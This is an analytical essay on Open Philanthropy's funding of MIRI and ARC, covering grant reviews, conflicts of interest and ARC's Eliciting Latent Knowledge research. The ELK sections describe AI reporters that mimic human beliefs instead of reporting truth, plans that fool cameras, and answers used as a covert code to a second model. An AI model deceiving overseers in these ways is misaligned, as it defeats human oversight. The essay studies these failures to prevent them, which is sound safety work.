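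The one enthusiastic reviewer was judging a stronger result than the dozen sceptical or lukewarm reviewers had, so that single review is better evidence than it may seem. Its advisors' opinions and arguments still left Open Philanthropy sceptical, on balance, that MIRI's research was valuable. But it had become more confident that the research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", partly because it was so different from other safety research. A funder that accepts many failures for the sake of a few large successes can reasonably pay for research with such a chance, even if it expects the research to fail.

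Signalling also mattered less by late 2017. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had made few grants in AI safety, so a large one to MIRI might have looked like a strong endorsement. It had since made several more grants in the field.

The size of the grant also depended on MIRI's plans. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project*, $1.25 million was half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend each year from 2018 to 2020. MIRI had to raise the other half elsewhere. Open Philanthropy generally avoided paying more than half of a group's costs, so that the group would not depend on it too heavily.

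Dewey, who had set out his view earlier in 2017, was less keen on expanding MIRI. He estimated that a mature version of this research had about a 10% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI. He thought it more promising to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, an idea he took largely from Christiano's writing. He still wanted somebody to fund MIRI's work, because few others would do it and a 10% chance was worth having. But he thought MIRI was already about the right size for that.

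Dewey came closer than anyone else at Open Philanthropy to publicly comparing MIRI's approach with Christiano's, and favored Christiano's. This helps explain why the funder might have welcomed ARC. But Dewey wrote it about four years before ARC existed and was discussing Christiano's earlier proposals, not ELK or heuristic arguments.

### The committee behind the 2019 and 2020 grants

A small committee of Open Philanthropy staff and trusted outside advisors set the amounts of MIRI's last two grants. Open Philanthropy began using this committee in 2019 because its staff had found it hard to decide how much to give several large grantees in the effective altruism community, whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers.

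According to Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, the members read material from each organisation, discussed it, and then each proposed how to divide a fixed budget among the grantees. They could also vote to save some of the money. Open Philanthropy averaged their proposals to set the final amounts, so one enthusiastic member can raise a grant considerably. If four of five members would give a group $1 million and the fifth would give it $6 million, the group gets $2 million, twice what most of them wanted. Open Philanthropy avoided a majority or consensus rule to leave room for individual judgement.

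Open Philanthropy did not publish the members' names or votes, so outsiders cannot tell whether MIRI's grants reflected broad support or the enthusiasm of one or two people. It did admit that it was not vetting these organisations as thoroughly as it would have liked, and that other donors sometimes thought its investigations were deeper than they were.

The grant pages from these years contain no new assessment of MIRI's research. In 2019 and again in 2020, Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the "basic pros and cons" much as it had in its earlier write-ups, and that the committee had set the amount. This is poor evidence that anyone had looked at agent foundations again, because Open Philanthropy used the same standard sentence for grants of $7.5 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which does no alignment research.

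### Did the bad reviews end the funding?

Open Philanthropy had MIRI's theory reviewed and increased its funding even though the reviews were bad. The reviews came before the first of the four general-support grants, and each later grant was larger per year than the one before. The largest came more than three years after the reviews, and the money ran until about 2022.

The reviews helped limit the 2016 grant to a third of the yearly amount MIRI could have received. They could also have ended the support later, because Open Philanthropy had warned that it probably wouldn't keep renewing it for more than two or three years without a stronger case for the research. But it renewed the support in 2017 because of logical induction, and made further grants in 2019 and 2020 without publishing any new argument for MIRI's theory.

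MIRI was growing too, so the larger grants don't mean that Open Philanthropy's opinion of agent foundations kept improving. MIRI (2020) said that the new grant and the rest of the 2019 one would together provide $4.38 million a year, or roughly 60% of its predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021. That implies a budget of about $7.3 million a year, nearly three times the conservative estimate behind the 2017 grant. About $1.46 million of the new grant was supposed to come from Ben Delo. Without his share, Open Philanthropy's main funders would have paid almost exactly half of MIRI's costs, as they had aimed to do since 2017. The committee may not have had that target in mind, but the increase is about what one would expect if Open Philanthropy's opinion had not changed and MIRI's budget had tripled.

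(Good Ventures may not have been the one to replace Delo's money. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* lists only $6,243,750, the grant without his share.)

By 2020, agent foundations was also no longer MIRI's main line of research, so the 2016 reviews were a poor guide to the work the grants funded. Open Philanthropy never published a review of the newer, engineering-heavy work.

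Open Philanthropy also gave no public reason for not renewing its support after 2020. An administrative change may have contributed. Good Ventures dates the 2020 grant to February of that year, so its two years would have run out around February 2022, the same month Open Philanthropy closed the committee and handed its role to other teams. Any new application from MIRI would have gone to people who had not set the earlier amounts. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the dates at least as well as the idea that reviews from 2016 ended MIRI's funding six years later.

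### No published assessment of ARC

Open Philanthropy made its first grant to ARC in March 2022, a month after it closed the committee. It wrote three sentences about each of the two ARC grants, without naming any reviewers, listing any papers, or saying whether it thought the research was good.

Short grant pages were normal by then. Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — General Support (2022)*, about a $625,000 grant to another AI safety group, is as short as the ARC pages. *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* follows the same format, though that grant was $5,160,000, more than three times ARC's two combined. MIRI's own grant pages had shrunk to a couple of paragraphs by 2019. The long 2016 review was the exception, so the short ARC pages aren't evidence that ARC got special treatment or that nobody examined its work. Staff probably wrote an internal assessment of ARC, as they normally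 did for a grant.

Open Philanthropy's opinions of MIRI and ARC can't be compared fairly, because outside academics reviewed MIRI's papers and there has been no comparable public review of ARC's. A sceptic could raise some of the academics' complaints, such as the distance between the mathematics and any working system, about almost any theoretical approach to alignment. A panel like the one in 2016 might have been just as unimpressed by ARC's work.

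The descriptions suggest one difference. In 2016 the advisors' strongest objection was that MIRI's theory would probably not apply to systems built with deep learning. Open Philanthropy described ARC as working on techniques that would suit existing machine-learning systems, which would answer the objection if ARC could develop them. But Open Philanthropy was describing ARC's aims, much as ARC itself did, and did not say how likely it thought ARC was to achieve them.

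## Advisory and personal ties between the funder and ARC

Open Philanthropy disclosed no relationships with ARC on either grant page, although it had several. ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, had been a technical advisor to Open Philanthropy. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher there, was engaged to him and had helped write ARC's first major report. Holden Karnofsky, who ran the funder's AI team, also advised ARC's evaluations team. These ties are all public, but they are spread across a footnote, staff biographies, an interview and a blog.

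### The disclosure rules

According to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, Open Philanthropy stopped publishing such ties by default in August 2017 and took most of the old disclosures off its website. Its view of what was important to share had changed, and it thought some disclosures had intruded unnecessarily on the privacy of staff and grantees. It kept a few that people had already discussed elsewhere or that readers needed to understand the basic case for a grant.

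Both ARC grants came more than four years after this change, so one would expect no disclosures whether or not Open Philanthropy had ties to ARC. Their absence isn't a sign that it treated ARC specially. Open Philanthropy kept the option of disclosing a tie when this would help other donors learn from its work, but did not do so here.

Staff still have to disclose their ties internally. According to Open Philanthropy's public summary of its conflict-of-interest policy, everyone who investigates grants keeps a list of relationships that could overlap with their work, including family, romantic partners, close friends, former employers, mentors and people they have mentored. Investigators update the list at least once a year. The legal team reviews it with the leadership and decides which conflicts are serious enough to need a remedy.

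The mildest remedy is to tell the people who approve the grant about the tie. A stronger one is to have an independent reviewer evaluate the grant, and the strongest is for the investigator to withdraw from the case. The choice depends on how close the tie is, how biased or unfair the decision might be or look, and whether a reasonable alternative reviewer is available. Ties are most common in fields with few experts, where a lack of alternative reviewers could lead to a weaker remedy.

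Among its examples of conflicts, Open Philanthropy lists a staff member whose spouse is an executive at a grantee, and a staff member who supervises the investigation of a grant to a friend. It does not treat a conflict as misconduct. But it says that failing to disclose one may count against an employee's performance. (This summary was online in 2025, and the rules may have been somewhat different in 2022.)

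### The ties, by date

The oldest tie is Christiano's role as a technical advisor to Open Philanthropy, which began by 2016. When Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI that year, it kept him as a reviewer but chose newer papers to guard against a conflict of interest from his possible past work with MIRI.

One of the few surviving disclosures also concerns him. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a grant of $30 million to OpenAI, about twenty times the two ARC grants combined. It disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Christiano and Dario Amodei, were also technical advisors to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, then its executive director. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela and was about to join OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement.

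Open Philanthropy consulted its technical advisors about that grant but did not say whether the two who worked at OpenAI took part. Its readers at least knew about the ties and could take them into account.

Open Philanthropy says Cotra joined its staff as a research analyst in July 2016. She was still a researcher there in December 2021, when ARC published *Eliciting latent knowledge*, the report that set out its main research problem. She was a co-author, and according to a footnote, she worked at Open Philanthropy and had "collaborated extensively" on the writing. If Open Philanthropy had asked her to assess ARC's research a few months later, she would have been assessing work that was partly her own.

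She and Christiano were engaged by then or soon afterwards. In a February 2022 blog post, excerpted on the wiki page *Ajeya Cotra*, Scott Alexander called Christiano her fiancé and said he had helped her with an earlier report on when human-level AI might arrive. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) dates its audio version of the post to 24 February, the month before the first ARC grant. Later comments on public forums describe the couple as married.

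Karnofsky's tie was to ARC's evaluations team, which later became METR. METR's biography, *Holden Karnofsky*, lists him as an unpaid advisor. It also discloses that his wife is president of the AI company Anthropic and that he has a financial stake in Anthropic and OpenAI through her. METR wrote the biography after leaving ARC, but he was already advising the team when it was new, probably by the time of the November 2022 grant.

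| Person | 2016–2017 | March 2022 | November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Technical advisor to Open Philanthropy; researcher at OpenAI by March 2017 | Head of ARC | Head of ARC |
| Ajeya Cotra | Research analyst at Open Philanthropy | Researcher at Open Philanthropy; had led no grants | Started leading grants at about this time |
| Holden Karnofsky | Executive director of Open Philanthropy | Ran its AI team | Ran its AI team; probably advised ARC's evaluations team |

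Nobody has published whether Christiano was still advising Open Philanthropy in 2022. Even if he had stopped, the people running its AI work had known him for years.

### Who handled the ARC grants?

Open Philanthropy has not said who investigated ARC's March or November grant, or whether anyone withdrew from the decision. It did name its investigators on the MIRI page in 2016.

Cotra almost certainly did not lead the March grant. In a 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, she said she had taken part in some earlier conversations about grants but had led no grants until after FTX collapsed in November 2022. Open Philanthropy then invited emergency applications from people who had lost funding promised by the FTX Foundation. Cotra helped, and made about 50 grants in roughly six weeks, mostly to academics and sometimes to AI safety nonprofits.

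Open Philanthropy granted ARC, an AI safety nonprofit, $1.25 million in the same month that ARC gave up exactly that amount of FTX money. The timing is awkward, but there is no public evidence that ARC applied to the emergency programme or that Cotra had any part in the grant. Open Philanthropy described the money as following its March support. Cotra's relationship with Christiano is an obvious reason for her to withdraw, so someone else most likely handled the grant.

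It is harder to guess who that was. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that by the time she considered taking over the technical safety grants, everyone who had worked on them had left, some for the FTX Foundation. She didn't say exactly when they left. If most had gone by November, Open Philanthropy had few people left who could judge ARC's theory and weren't closely tied to ARC.

Karnofsky may well have approved one or both grants, since he ran the AI team. If he did, telling him about a conflict of interest would have been a weak safeguard, because he had once lived with ARC's founder, he managed the founder's fiancée, and by November he was probably advising part of ARC. Open Philanthropy might have passed the decision to someone else for these reasons, but it has not said so.

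Karnofsky's advisory role is also a poor explanation for any support for theory, because he was advising the evaluators, not the theorists. The grants were for general support, so his role gave him a reason to want ARC as a whole to do well, but no particular reason to prefer its theory to anyone else's.

### Why close ties might be a problem

People tend to think well of their friends' work, and they usually can't tell how much of that opinion comes from the friendship. The problem is worse for theoretical research because donors have so little other evidence to judge it by. A donor can count the malaria nets a charity has handed out, but no donor could have checked in 2022 whether ARC's ideas would work on AI systems that nobody had built.

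Cotra said that most of Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants from 2015 to 2022 seemed in the end to depend on rules of thumb such as "This person's a cool researcher and they care about AI safety." She thought this was reasonable, but wanted a fuller account of what problem each line of research addressed and why it might succeed. Knowing someone personally is likely to affect a judgement of their character and talent more than a judgement of a proof.

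Friends also share assumptions. Daniel Dewey, who had evaluated MIRI's research for Open Philanthropy, based his preferred approach largely on Christiano's writing. If Open Philanthropy's staff learned to think about alignment partly from Christiano, it is unsurprising that they found his research promising, and their agreement is weaker evidence than the same opinion from someone who reached it independently. Recusing one conflicted person does not solve this, because the colleagues who take over have read the same essays.

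Personal ties may also put outsiders at a disadvantage. When Cotra took over the technical grants in late 2023, she used a lighter test for renewals and for people who already knew the staff and approached them. She considered whether they seemed to care about the right risks and had a good research record, but did not insist on being able to defend the technical case herself. This let her make grants quickly, but an equally good theorist whom nobody at Open Philanthropy knew would have had more trouble being considered in the same way. Alexander guessed in 2022 that Open Philanthropy controlled most of the money in AI safety. If he was right, a theorist it overlooked had few other sources of funding.

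Finally, outsiders have to trust that the internal process worked. Even a sound grant can look like a favour if the public learns of a marriage or an old house-share from a forum comment.

### Why a funder might accept them

Open Philanthropy argues that it would miss some of its best opportunities if it excluded every grantee its investigators know personally. It hires people with long experience and strong connections in a field, who inevitably know many of the others who are good at it. In 2022 only a small group of researchers worked full-time on the theory of AI alignment. A rule against funding acquaintances would have excluded a large share of them, or left the decisions to people who knew little about the subject.

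The 2016 review of MIRI illustrates the difficulty. The outside academics could assess the mathematics, but Open Philanthropy relied on its own advisors to judge whether it mattered for AI safety. Christiano had thought about that question the longest, which is why he was the advisor most likely to have worked with MIRI.

Personal knowledge can also be good evidence. Cotra had spent enough time with ARC's researchers to write a long technical report with them, so she would have known things about how carefully they reasoned that an academic could not learn from reading the report for a few days. She had also seen their work when ARC had two researchers and almost no published results, so there was little for an outside panel to review.

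This is a convincing reason to use what friends know, but not to let them decide. A funder can ask someone who knows the applicant for information and have someone else make the judgement, which is roughly the role of Open Philanthropy's independent reviewers. The small size of the field also does not justify keeping the ties private. Open Philanthropy could have made the same two grants and added a sentence about Christiano's advisory role and Cotra's part in the ELK report.

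Its argument for leaving out that sentence is privacy. Privacy is a fair reason not to mention an engagement, even one that a popular blog had reported, since the couple might not have wanted a permanent notice on a grant page. It is a much weaker reason for leaving out the professional ties, because ARC had told readers about Cotra's job and Open Philanthropy had been naming Christiano as an advisor since 2016.

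Karnofsky later wrote that he could not claim impartiality while married to the president of an AI company, and that selling her shares would make little difference. He made the comment in a reply under his job announcement, *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*. By that standard, Cotra could not have been impartial about ARC either, although she had no known financial stake in it.

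### Did the ties affect the money?

Christiano was the most optimistic of the four advisors about MIRI's work. If he had used his position to steer money away from rival theorists, his advice on MIRI is where one would expect to see it. Past collaboration may have biased him towards MIRI, but that bias would have made him less likely to clear the way for ARC, which he founded five years later.

The 2016 advice can't show whether his friends favoured him in 2022. The sizes of the grants are slightly better evidence. ARC's total for that year lies between Open Philanthropy's general-support grants to FAR AI and to the Center for AI Safety, so ARC doesn't stand out, though the groups differed in size and the work they did.

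ARC's second grant, which covered two years, ran out in November 2024, and Open Philanthropy published no renewal. From late 2023, Cotra's job included investigating renewals of technical safety grants. A renewal for ARC would normally have come up while she led that programme, or during the four-month sabbatical she began in September 2024. If personal ties were enough to keep ARC funded, this is when one would most expect a renewal.

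ARC had other donors, so another possible explanation is that it did not ask for more money. Cotra's position may also have made a grant to ARC harder for staff to approve, in which case the ties would have cost ARC money. Either way, it is difficult to argue from the published grants that ARC benefited from having a friend in charge of the programme.

Support from donors without these ties provides another check. Jaan Tallinn also funded ARC, and in late 2022 he was due to give it more than Open Philanthropy's two grants combined. The FTX Foundation's $1.25 million is weaker evidence of independent support, because some of Open Philanthropy's former technical safety staff had gone to work there.

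Christiano also had a strong public record. He had led alignment research at OpenAI and done foundational work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training AI systems on people's judgements of their output. Even a funder who had never met him would have had good reason to pay for a year of one researcher's time at his new organisation. The ties probably made the first grant quicker and easier, but there is little sign that ARC needed them to get it.

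### ARC's board and Christiano's later posts

The Alignment Research Center listed Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Ben Hoskin as its board members in 2026. Neither Cotra nor Karnofsky was among them, though the board may have had other members in 2022. Shlegeris provides an indirect link because he runs Redwood Research, another AI safety group. According to Redwood's *Ajeya Cotra*, Cotra sat on Redwood's board while she led Open Philanthropy's technical grantmaking.

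Cotra has since left the funder and now works at METR on the risks of losing control of advanced AI (METR, *Ajeya Cotra*). METR began as ARC's evaluations team.

Christiano left the day-to-day running of ARC to become technical lead at the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body that tests advanced models, and stayed on when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). An older biography, MATS's *Paul Christiano*, describes him as a technical advisor there who had "previously" run ARC. His government work began before the change of administration in January 2025. Jacob Hilton led ARC's theory work in his absence, so any later decision about ARC is less likely to have been simply a decision about Christiano.

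In August 2026 Christiano announced that he had returned to ARC as executive director, a title he had already used on his website in July. He kept an advisory post at CAISI and said he would focus for the next six months on ARC's research into explaining the behaviour of neural networks.

A month later, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, appointed him to its board and to the committee that oversees safety and security across the company. He is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he was joining the boards of both the nonprofit and the company. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge all AI developers by behaviour and results they can verify.

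The appointment created a new conflict of interest, because CAISI evaluates models from companies such as OpenAI. In a note under the announcement, the OpenAI Foundation said that Christiano would recuse himself in his government role from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

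## Eliciting latent knowledge: the problem ARC set itself

When Open Philanthropy made its first grant to ARC in March 2022, ARC had one major publication, its December 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). If the funder's staff assessed ARC's theory then, they had little else to judge it by. In the report, ARC described a problem, tried nine ways of solving it, and concluded that it could not rely on any of them.

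### The diamond in the vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, ARC imagines a diamond in a vault whose defences are so complicated that only an AI system can operate them. The core of the system is a neural network called the predictor, which takes the current camera picture and a sequence of actions the vault could carry out, and forecasts what the camera will show next. People rate some of these forecasts, engineers train another program to copy the ratings, and the system searches for actions whose forecast that program would rate highly.

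People rate only the video, so a plan that keeps the diamond safe and a plan that leaves a convincing fake on the pedestal get the same rating if their videos look the same. The more complicated the plans become, the harder it is to spot the difference by reading the list of actions.

ARC starts from the premise that the predictor must already contain the missing information. It can't correctly forecast that the camera will keep showing a diamond after a theft unless something in its calculations represents the fake, or the tampering with the camera. This knowledge is "latent" because the predictor uses it but it doesn't appear in the video. If the owner could ask the predictor "Is the diamond still in the room?" and get an honest answer, she could reject the bad plans without understanding how they worked.

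The owner could also install more cameras. ARC thought this was sensible but didn't want to depend on it, because a capable enough security system might find plans that fool every camera, and she would have to keep improving the cameras to keep up with it.

The vault example illustrates a larger worry, that an AI system might one day run factories or companies in ways nobody can follow while every measurement looks fine. ARC hoped that honest answers to plain questions, such as whether the people in a predicted future are really safe, would be enough to define a goal that such a system could safely pursue. It left questions with no clear answer, and ideas that people don't yet have, out of the problem.

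### Two reporters that look the same in training

To find out what the predictor knows, ARC proposes training a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions in ordinary language. The obvious way to train it is to ask people what happened in clips they fully understand and reward the reporter for giving the same answers. One then hopes it will also answer honestly about clips that people don't understand.

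This training could produce either of two reporters. A *direct translator* finds the part of the predictor's calculations that represents the diamond and puts it into human terms. For instance, the predictor might represent what is at every point in space, while people think in terms of "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". The translator finds the points where the diamond is and picks the matching description. A *human simulator* uses only the predicted video and answers with what a person would conclude from watching it.

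Suppose that people label 1,000 clips and get 10 of them wrong, because in those 10 a robber swapped the diamond for a glass copy that nobody noticed. (The numbers are invented.)

| Clips | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 990 that people understood | Correct | Agrees on 990 | Agrees on 990 |
| 10 with a glass copy | "Still there" (wrong) | Agrees on 0 | Agrees on 10 |
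| **Total agreement** | | **990 of 1,000** | **1,000 of 1,000** |

Training rewards agreement with the labels, so it favours the human simulator over the honest reporter, which loses points when it answers correctly and the label is wrong. The human simulator has this advantage only when the labellers' mistakes follow a pattern. If the labellers had pressed the wrong button at random ten times, the human simulator couldn't have predicted those mistakes either.

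Throwing out the 10 bad clips doesn't solve the problem, because both reporters then agree with all 990 remaining labels and nothing in the data favours the honest one. ARC spent most of its effort on this tie because it thought bad labels were easier to deal with. For example, people could mark an answer as wrong only when they were sure, or engineers could find and recheck the few clips that most strongly push the reporter towards human simulation. ARC also pointed out that a reporter that needs only 10,000 examples can tolerate any error rate well below 1 in 10,000. The rate of 1 in 100 in this invented example is far too high.

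*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves versions of both points. It represents the AI system's surroundings as a diagram of causes and effects, in which the people giving feedback can observe some variables and only guess at others. If those people make mistakes the system can learn to predict, any system that does as well as possible under all conditions ends up as the simulator. If they make no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce the simulator, unless the method has some way of choosing between systems that behave equally well.

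That leaves open how often it would happen. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the system and the people divide the world into the same variables. This sets aside ARC's greatest worry, that a powerful predictor might represent the world in terms so foreign that nobody could tell which part of the representation meant "diamond".

### The builder and the breaker

ARC calls the person who proposes a training method the builder and the person who attacks it the breaker. The breaker describes how a predictor might work internally and a bad reporter that the proposed training could then produce. The breaker wins by showing that this reporter would give a plainly wrong answer to a question the predictor has the information to answer correctly. The case has to be possible, but it doesn't have to be likely.

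Most of ARC's cases use a predictor that reasons with a Bayes net, a web of variables linked by probabilities. A real network would be much messier. ARC replies that a method meant to work whatever the network learns shouldn't fail when the network happens to reason neatly. It also argues that messiness would probably make honesty harder to train.

This was quite different from MIRI's way of working. ARC listed problems it was leaving aside, including decision theory, the concept of agency, and what it means to define honesty. It expected some of them to come up again, but thought they would be easier to handle once a concrete case required an answer. ARC also stated ELK in terms of trained neural networks, so the strongest objection Open Philanthropy's advisors made to MIRI's theory in 2016 has less force against ELK.

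ARC did discuss a more general objection it had heard from many machine-learning researchers, that alignment theory lacked feedback, so theorists couldn't tell whether they were making progress. ARC shared the concern, but argued that a precise counterexample gives feedback much as a failed experiment does. This is partly right, because a counterexample can show that a method is not guaranteed to work. But only an experiment can show whether the method works on a given network, and ARC's report contained no experiments.

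### Four proposals and how they fail

One of ARC's ideas is to get labels from somebody who knows more than the viewers. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the viewers, and then says what happened. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while a viewer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that copies the viewer gets the answer wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

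The breaker responds with a better simulator, which models a viewer patient enough to check all hundred weaknesses. This simulator gets every training example right that the translator gets right, but it fails later, when the AI system finds an attack that relies on physics no human knows.

ARC concluded that better data probably wouldn't be enough, and turned to penalties based on how the reporter works inside. One option was to penalise complicated reporters, since a human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think, while a translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones. But the dictionary may have to grow with the predictor, while the model of human thinking stays the same size. If the predictor represents the world as atoms or fields, the rule for "there are three people in the room" could be longer than a full description of human reasoning.

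A penalty on computing time looks more promising. The predictor has already computed where the diamond is, so a translator can look up the result, while a simulator has to redo a person's reasoning for each question. The breaker replies that this reasoning may be easy for all the clips in the training set. The simulator's computing time then stays fixed, while a translator might have to search through a predictor with ten trillion variables. ARC left this proposal open because somebody might still devise questions for which simulating a person takes more computing time than translating honestly.

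ARC also considered the order in which the predictor computes things. It has to determine whether the robber takes the diamond before it can finish predicting the video, so one could penalise reporters that wait for the video. The counterexample is a careful robber who first rigs the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once he has rigged the camera, people will certainly believe the diamond is safe, but whether he will take it is still undecided. A reporter penalised for waiting can answer "safe" at that point, and it will be wrong if he then takes the diamond.

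None of this proves that ELK is impossible. ARC thought the proposals had at least narrowed the cases in which training would produce a bad reporter. Christiano gave a 25% chance of major progress within a year, and ARC was optimistic that by the end of 2022 it would either be well on the way to a solution or have a clear idea of why the problem was hard.

### The prize contest

In January and February 2022, ARC invited anyone to take the builder's role by proposing training methods. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* (2022) offered $5,000 for any method that survived all the counterexamples published so far. An entry could win $50,000 if it was new to ARC and either looked promising enough or could be defeated only with a new idea.

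ARC received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, according to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022). It gave 32 prizes of between $5,000 and $20,000, and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. Nobody won the top prize. ARC was surprised by how good the entries were. Several contained tricks or counterexamples it hadn't seen, but most entries explored approaches it had already considered. This suggests that ARC had covered the obvious ideas well, and that a much larger group had no clearly better ones.

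The largest group of winning proposals used a second AI system as a check. A direct translator's answers contain information about hidden events, while a human simulator's answers only restate what the video suggests. So one could give the reporter's answers to the second system, ask it to guess the predictor's internal state, and reward the reporter when its answers help. ARC objected that a reporter could use false answers as a code. Its answers about things the cameras can't settle could pass information to the second system while seeming plausible to people.

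Other entrants proposed starting with a simple predictor, for which honest translation is easy, and updating the reporter in small steps as the predictor improves. ARC noted that many machine-learning researchers have a similar hope, that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that learns an entirely new way of forecasting alongside the old one. The reporter then has to learn to translate the new part all at once, and adding a human simulator for that part may be simpler.

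The contest also attracted people who had worked on MIRI's research, although ARC's and MIRI's theories had different starting points. Ramana Kumar and Abram Demski, who had each co-written one of the MIRI papers that Open Philanthropy reviewed in 2016, were among the winners. Jacob Hilton, who later led ARC's theory work, won prizes in the first round.

*ELK First Round Contest Winners* (2022) mentions that ARC would have awarded Holden Karnofsky $15,000, but he was ineligible because he was on ARC's board. He also ran Open Philanthropy's AI team, and the first grant followed within about two months. His tie to ARC was therefore closer than his later advisory role with the evaluations team suggests. It also extended to ARC's theoretical work, since he understood ELK well enough to write proposals that ARC considered worth a prize.

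The prizes totaled slightly more than Open Philanthropy's first grant of $265,000. No public record shows which donor funded them.

### Is the worst case too strict a standard?

ARC acknowledged that worst-case work may reject methods that would have succeeded, and that caveat applies to these proposals. A predictor made of ten trillion variables, with a translation longer than a description of the human mind, may never exist. ARC conceded in the contest rules that such situations "may or may not come up in practice".

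ARC argues that waiting until such cases appear could be too late. A method that works on systems about as capable as people could stop working soon afterwards, and if progress is fast, nobody may have time to develop another. Experiments on today's models may not reveal the problem in advance, because those models are too weak to show it.

This is a good reason for some researchers to study the worst case, but not to discard every idea that fails there. ARC largely agreed. It thought a practical best guess at ELK would use many of the ideas it had rejected, and that experimenters would know what to look out for if they understood how those ideas could fail.

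The impossibility theorem strengthens one part of ARC's case by showing that a developer can't get certainty from rewarding good answers alone, however carefully people check them. ARC had anticipated this when it told contestants that they would probably have to "open up the black box". The theorem doesn't rule out ARC's penalties on complexity and computing time, because they distinguish between systems that behave the same.

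### Reading knowledge from real models

Since 2021, other researchers have tried to extract hidden knowledge from real language models. They usually train a probe, a small classifier that predicts something, such as whether a statement is true, from the network's internal activity.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), by Alex Mallen and colleagues, trained models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes in the middle layers usually still found the right answer. On a standard measure of telling true from false, the best probe recovered 89% of the performance the models lost by answering untruthfully.

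This result supports ARC's hope that a network can represent the truth in a readable form while outputting something else. But Mallen and colleagues needed to know the right answers to score the probes. On such questions, the truth is the same as what a well-informed person believes. A probe could be tracking either one, so a high score doesn't show which of ARC's two reporters the probe resembles.

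Some apparent successes may involve no hidden knowledge. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) examined the usual setting, in which a model writes out an answer and a probe judges whether it is correct. A simple classifier that used ten features of the visible text did at least as well as the probes. The researchers then designed a task in which the text held no clues to the answer. The model had to judge a claim about where an ant ends up after moving around a grid. On short paths, a probe scored 0.70 and the model's own output scored 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. On paths too long for the model to follow, the scores were 0.58 and 0.54, which the researchers treated as no hidden knowledge. A model can therefore hold more information than its output shows, but in this test the difference was modest and appeared only when the model had partly worked out the answer.

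Many of these experiments use models that researchers have trained to hide something. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) covers a more realistic case, Chinese models that already withhold information, and includes tests of probes for truthfulness. But people know the censored facts, whereas ELK is about facts that nobody outside the model knows.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) comes closer to ARC's original question because it is about training a model to answer well under better oversight than people can provide. The model learns to respond to evaluators of different quality from examples labeled with the level of oversight. After training, the developers ask it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator.

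ARC had received similar proposals in its contest. It worried that the model might learn how people at each level of care would judge an answer, and then behave unpredictably when asked about a level that no real evaluator had reached. Experiments can show whether the method carries over to somewhat better evaluators, but they can't easily test whether it carries over to an ideal evaluator, since nobody has one to compare with.

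### From honest answers to explanations

By late 2022, ARC had a different approach to the vault problem. In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), Christiano suggested asking why the predictor expects to see a diamond, instead of training a reporter to say where the diamond is.

In ordinary clips, the diamond stays on camera because light keeps bouncing off the same stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps it for a fake between two frames, the diamond still seems to stay put, but now because the robber made a good copy. Even a copy perfect down to the last atom would be there for an unusual reason. If ARC could find the normal explanation inside the predictor, it could check whether that explanation still applied to a new clip, and raise an alarm if it didn't. It would not need to translate the predictor's ideas into human ones, so it would avoid the problem of choosing between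 the two reporters.

ARC hoped that heuristic arguments could supply these explanations, and it had already spent much of 2022 trying to define such arguments precisely. Open Philanthropy made its second grant in the same month that Christiano described the new plan, and ARC's theoretical work during the grant's two-year term was mostly about explanations.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025), from the nonprofit AI research group EleutherAI, later tested simpler anomaly detectors on models with built-in quirks like those in Mallen's experiment. The detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. They looked for unusual internal activity and did not use explanations of the kind ARC wanted, so the result is only weak evidence against ARC's plan. It does suggest that simpler substitutes won't be reliable enough when the stakes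 are high.

ELK has since become a smaller part of ARC's agenda. In 2024 Hilton still listed it as one of two problems that explanations of networks might help solve. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by an ARC researcher, marked anomaly detection as optional and "mostly on the back burner". The researcher couldn't say how it would work and doubted that anyone else at ARC could, though many colleagues still thought it was possible.

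Christiano hasn't given up on the idea either. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he wrote that explanations should help developers train a system according to the causes of what they observe, which is the idea behind the vault example. But ARC had not spent much time on this recently, because he expected finding explanations at all to be the harder problem.

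## Heuristic arguments: estimating what a computation does without running it

ARC needed a precise idea of what an explanation is before it could ask why a predictor expects to see a diamond. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, November 2022) was a first attempt at one, and ARC's later theory builds on it.

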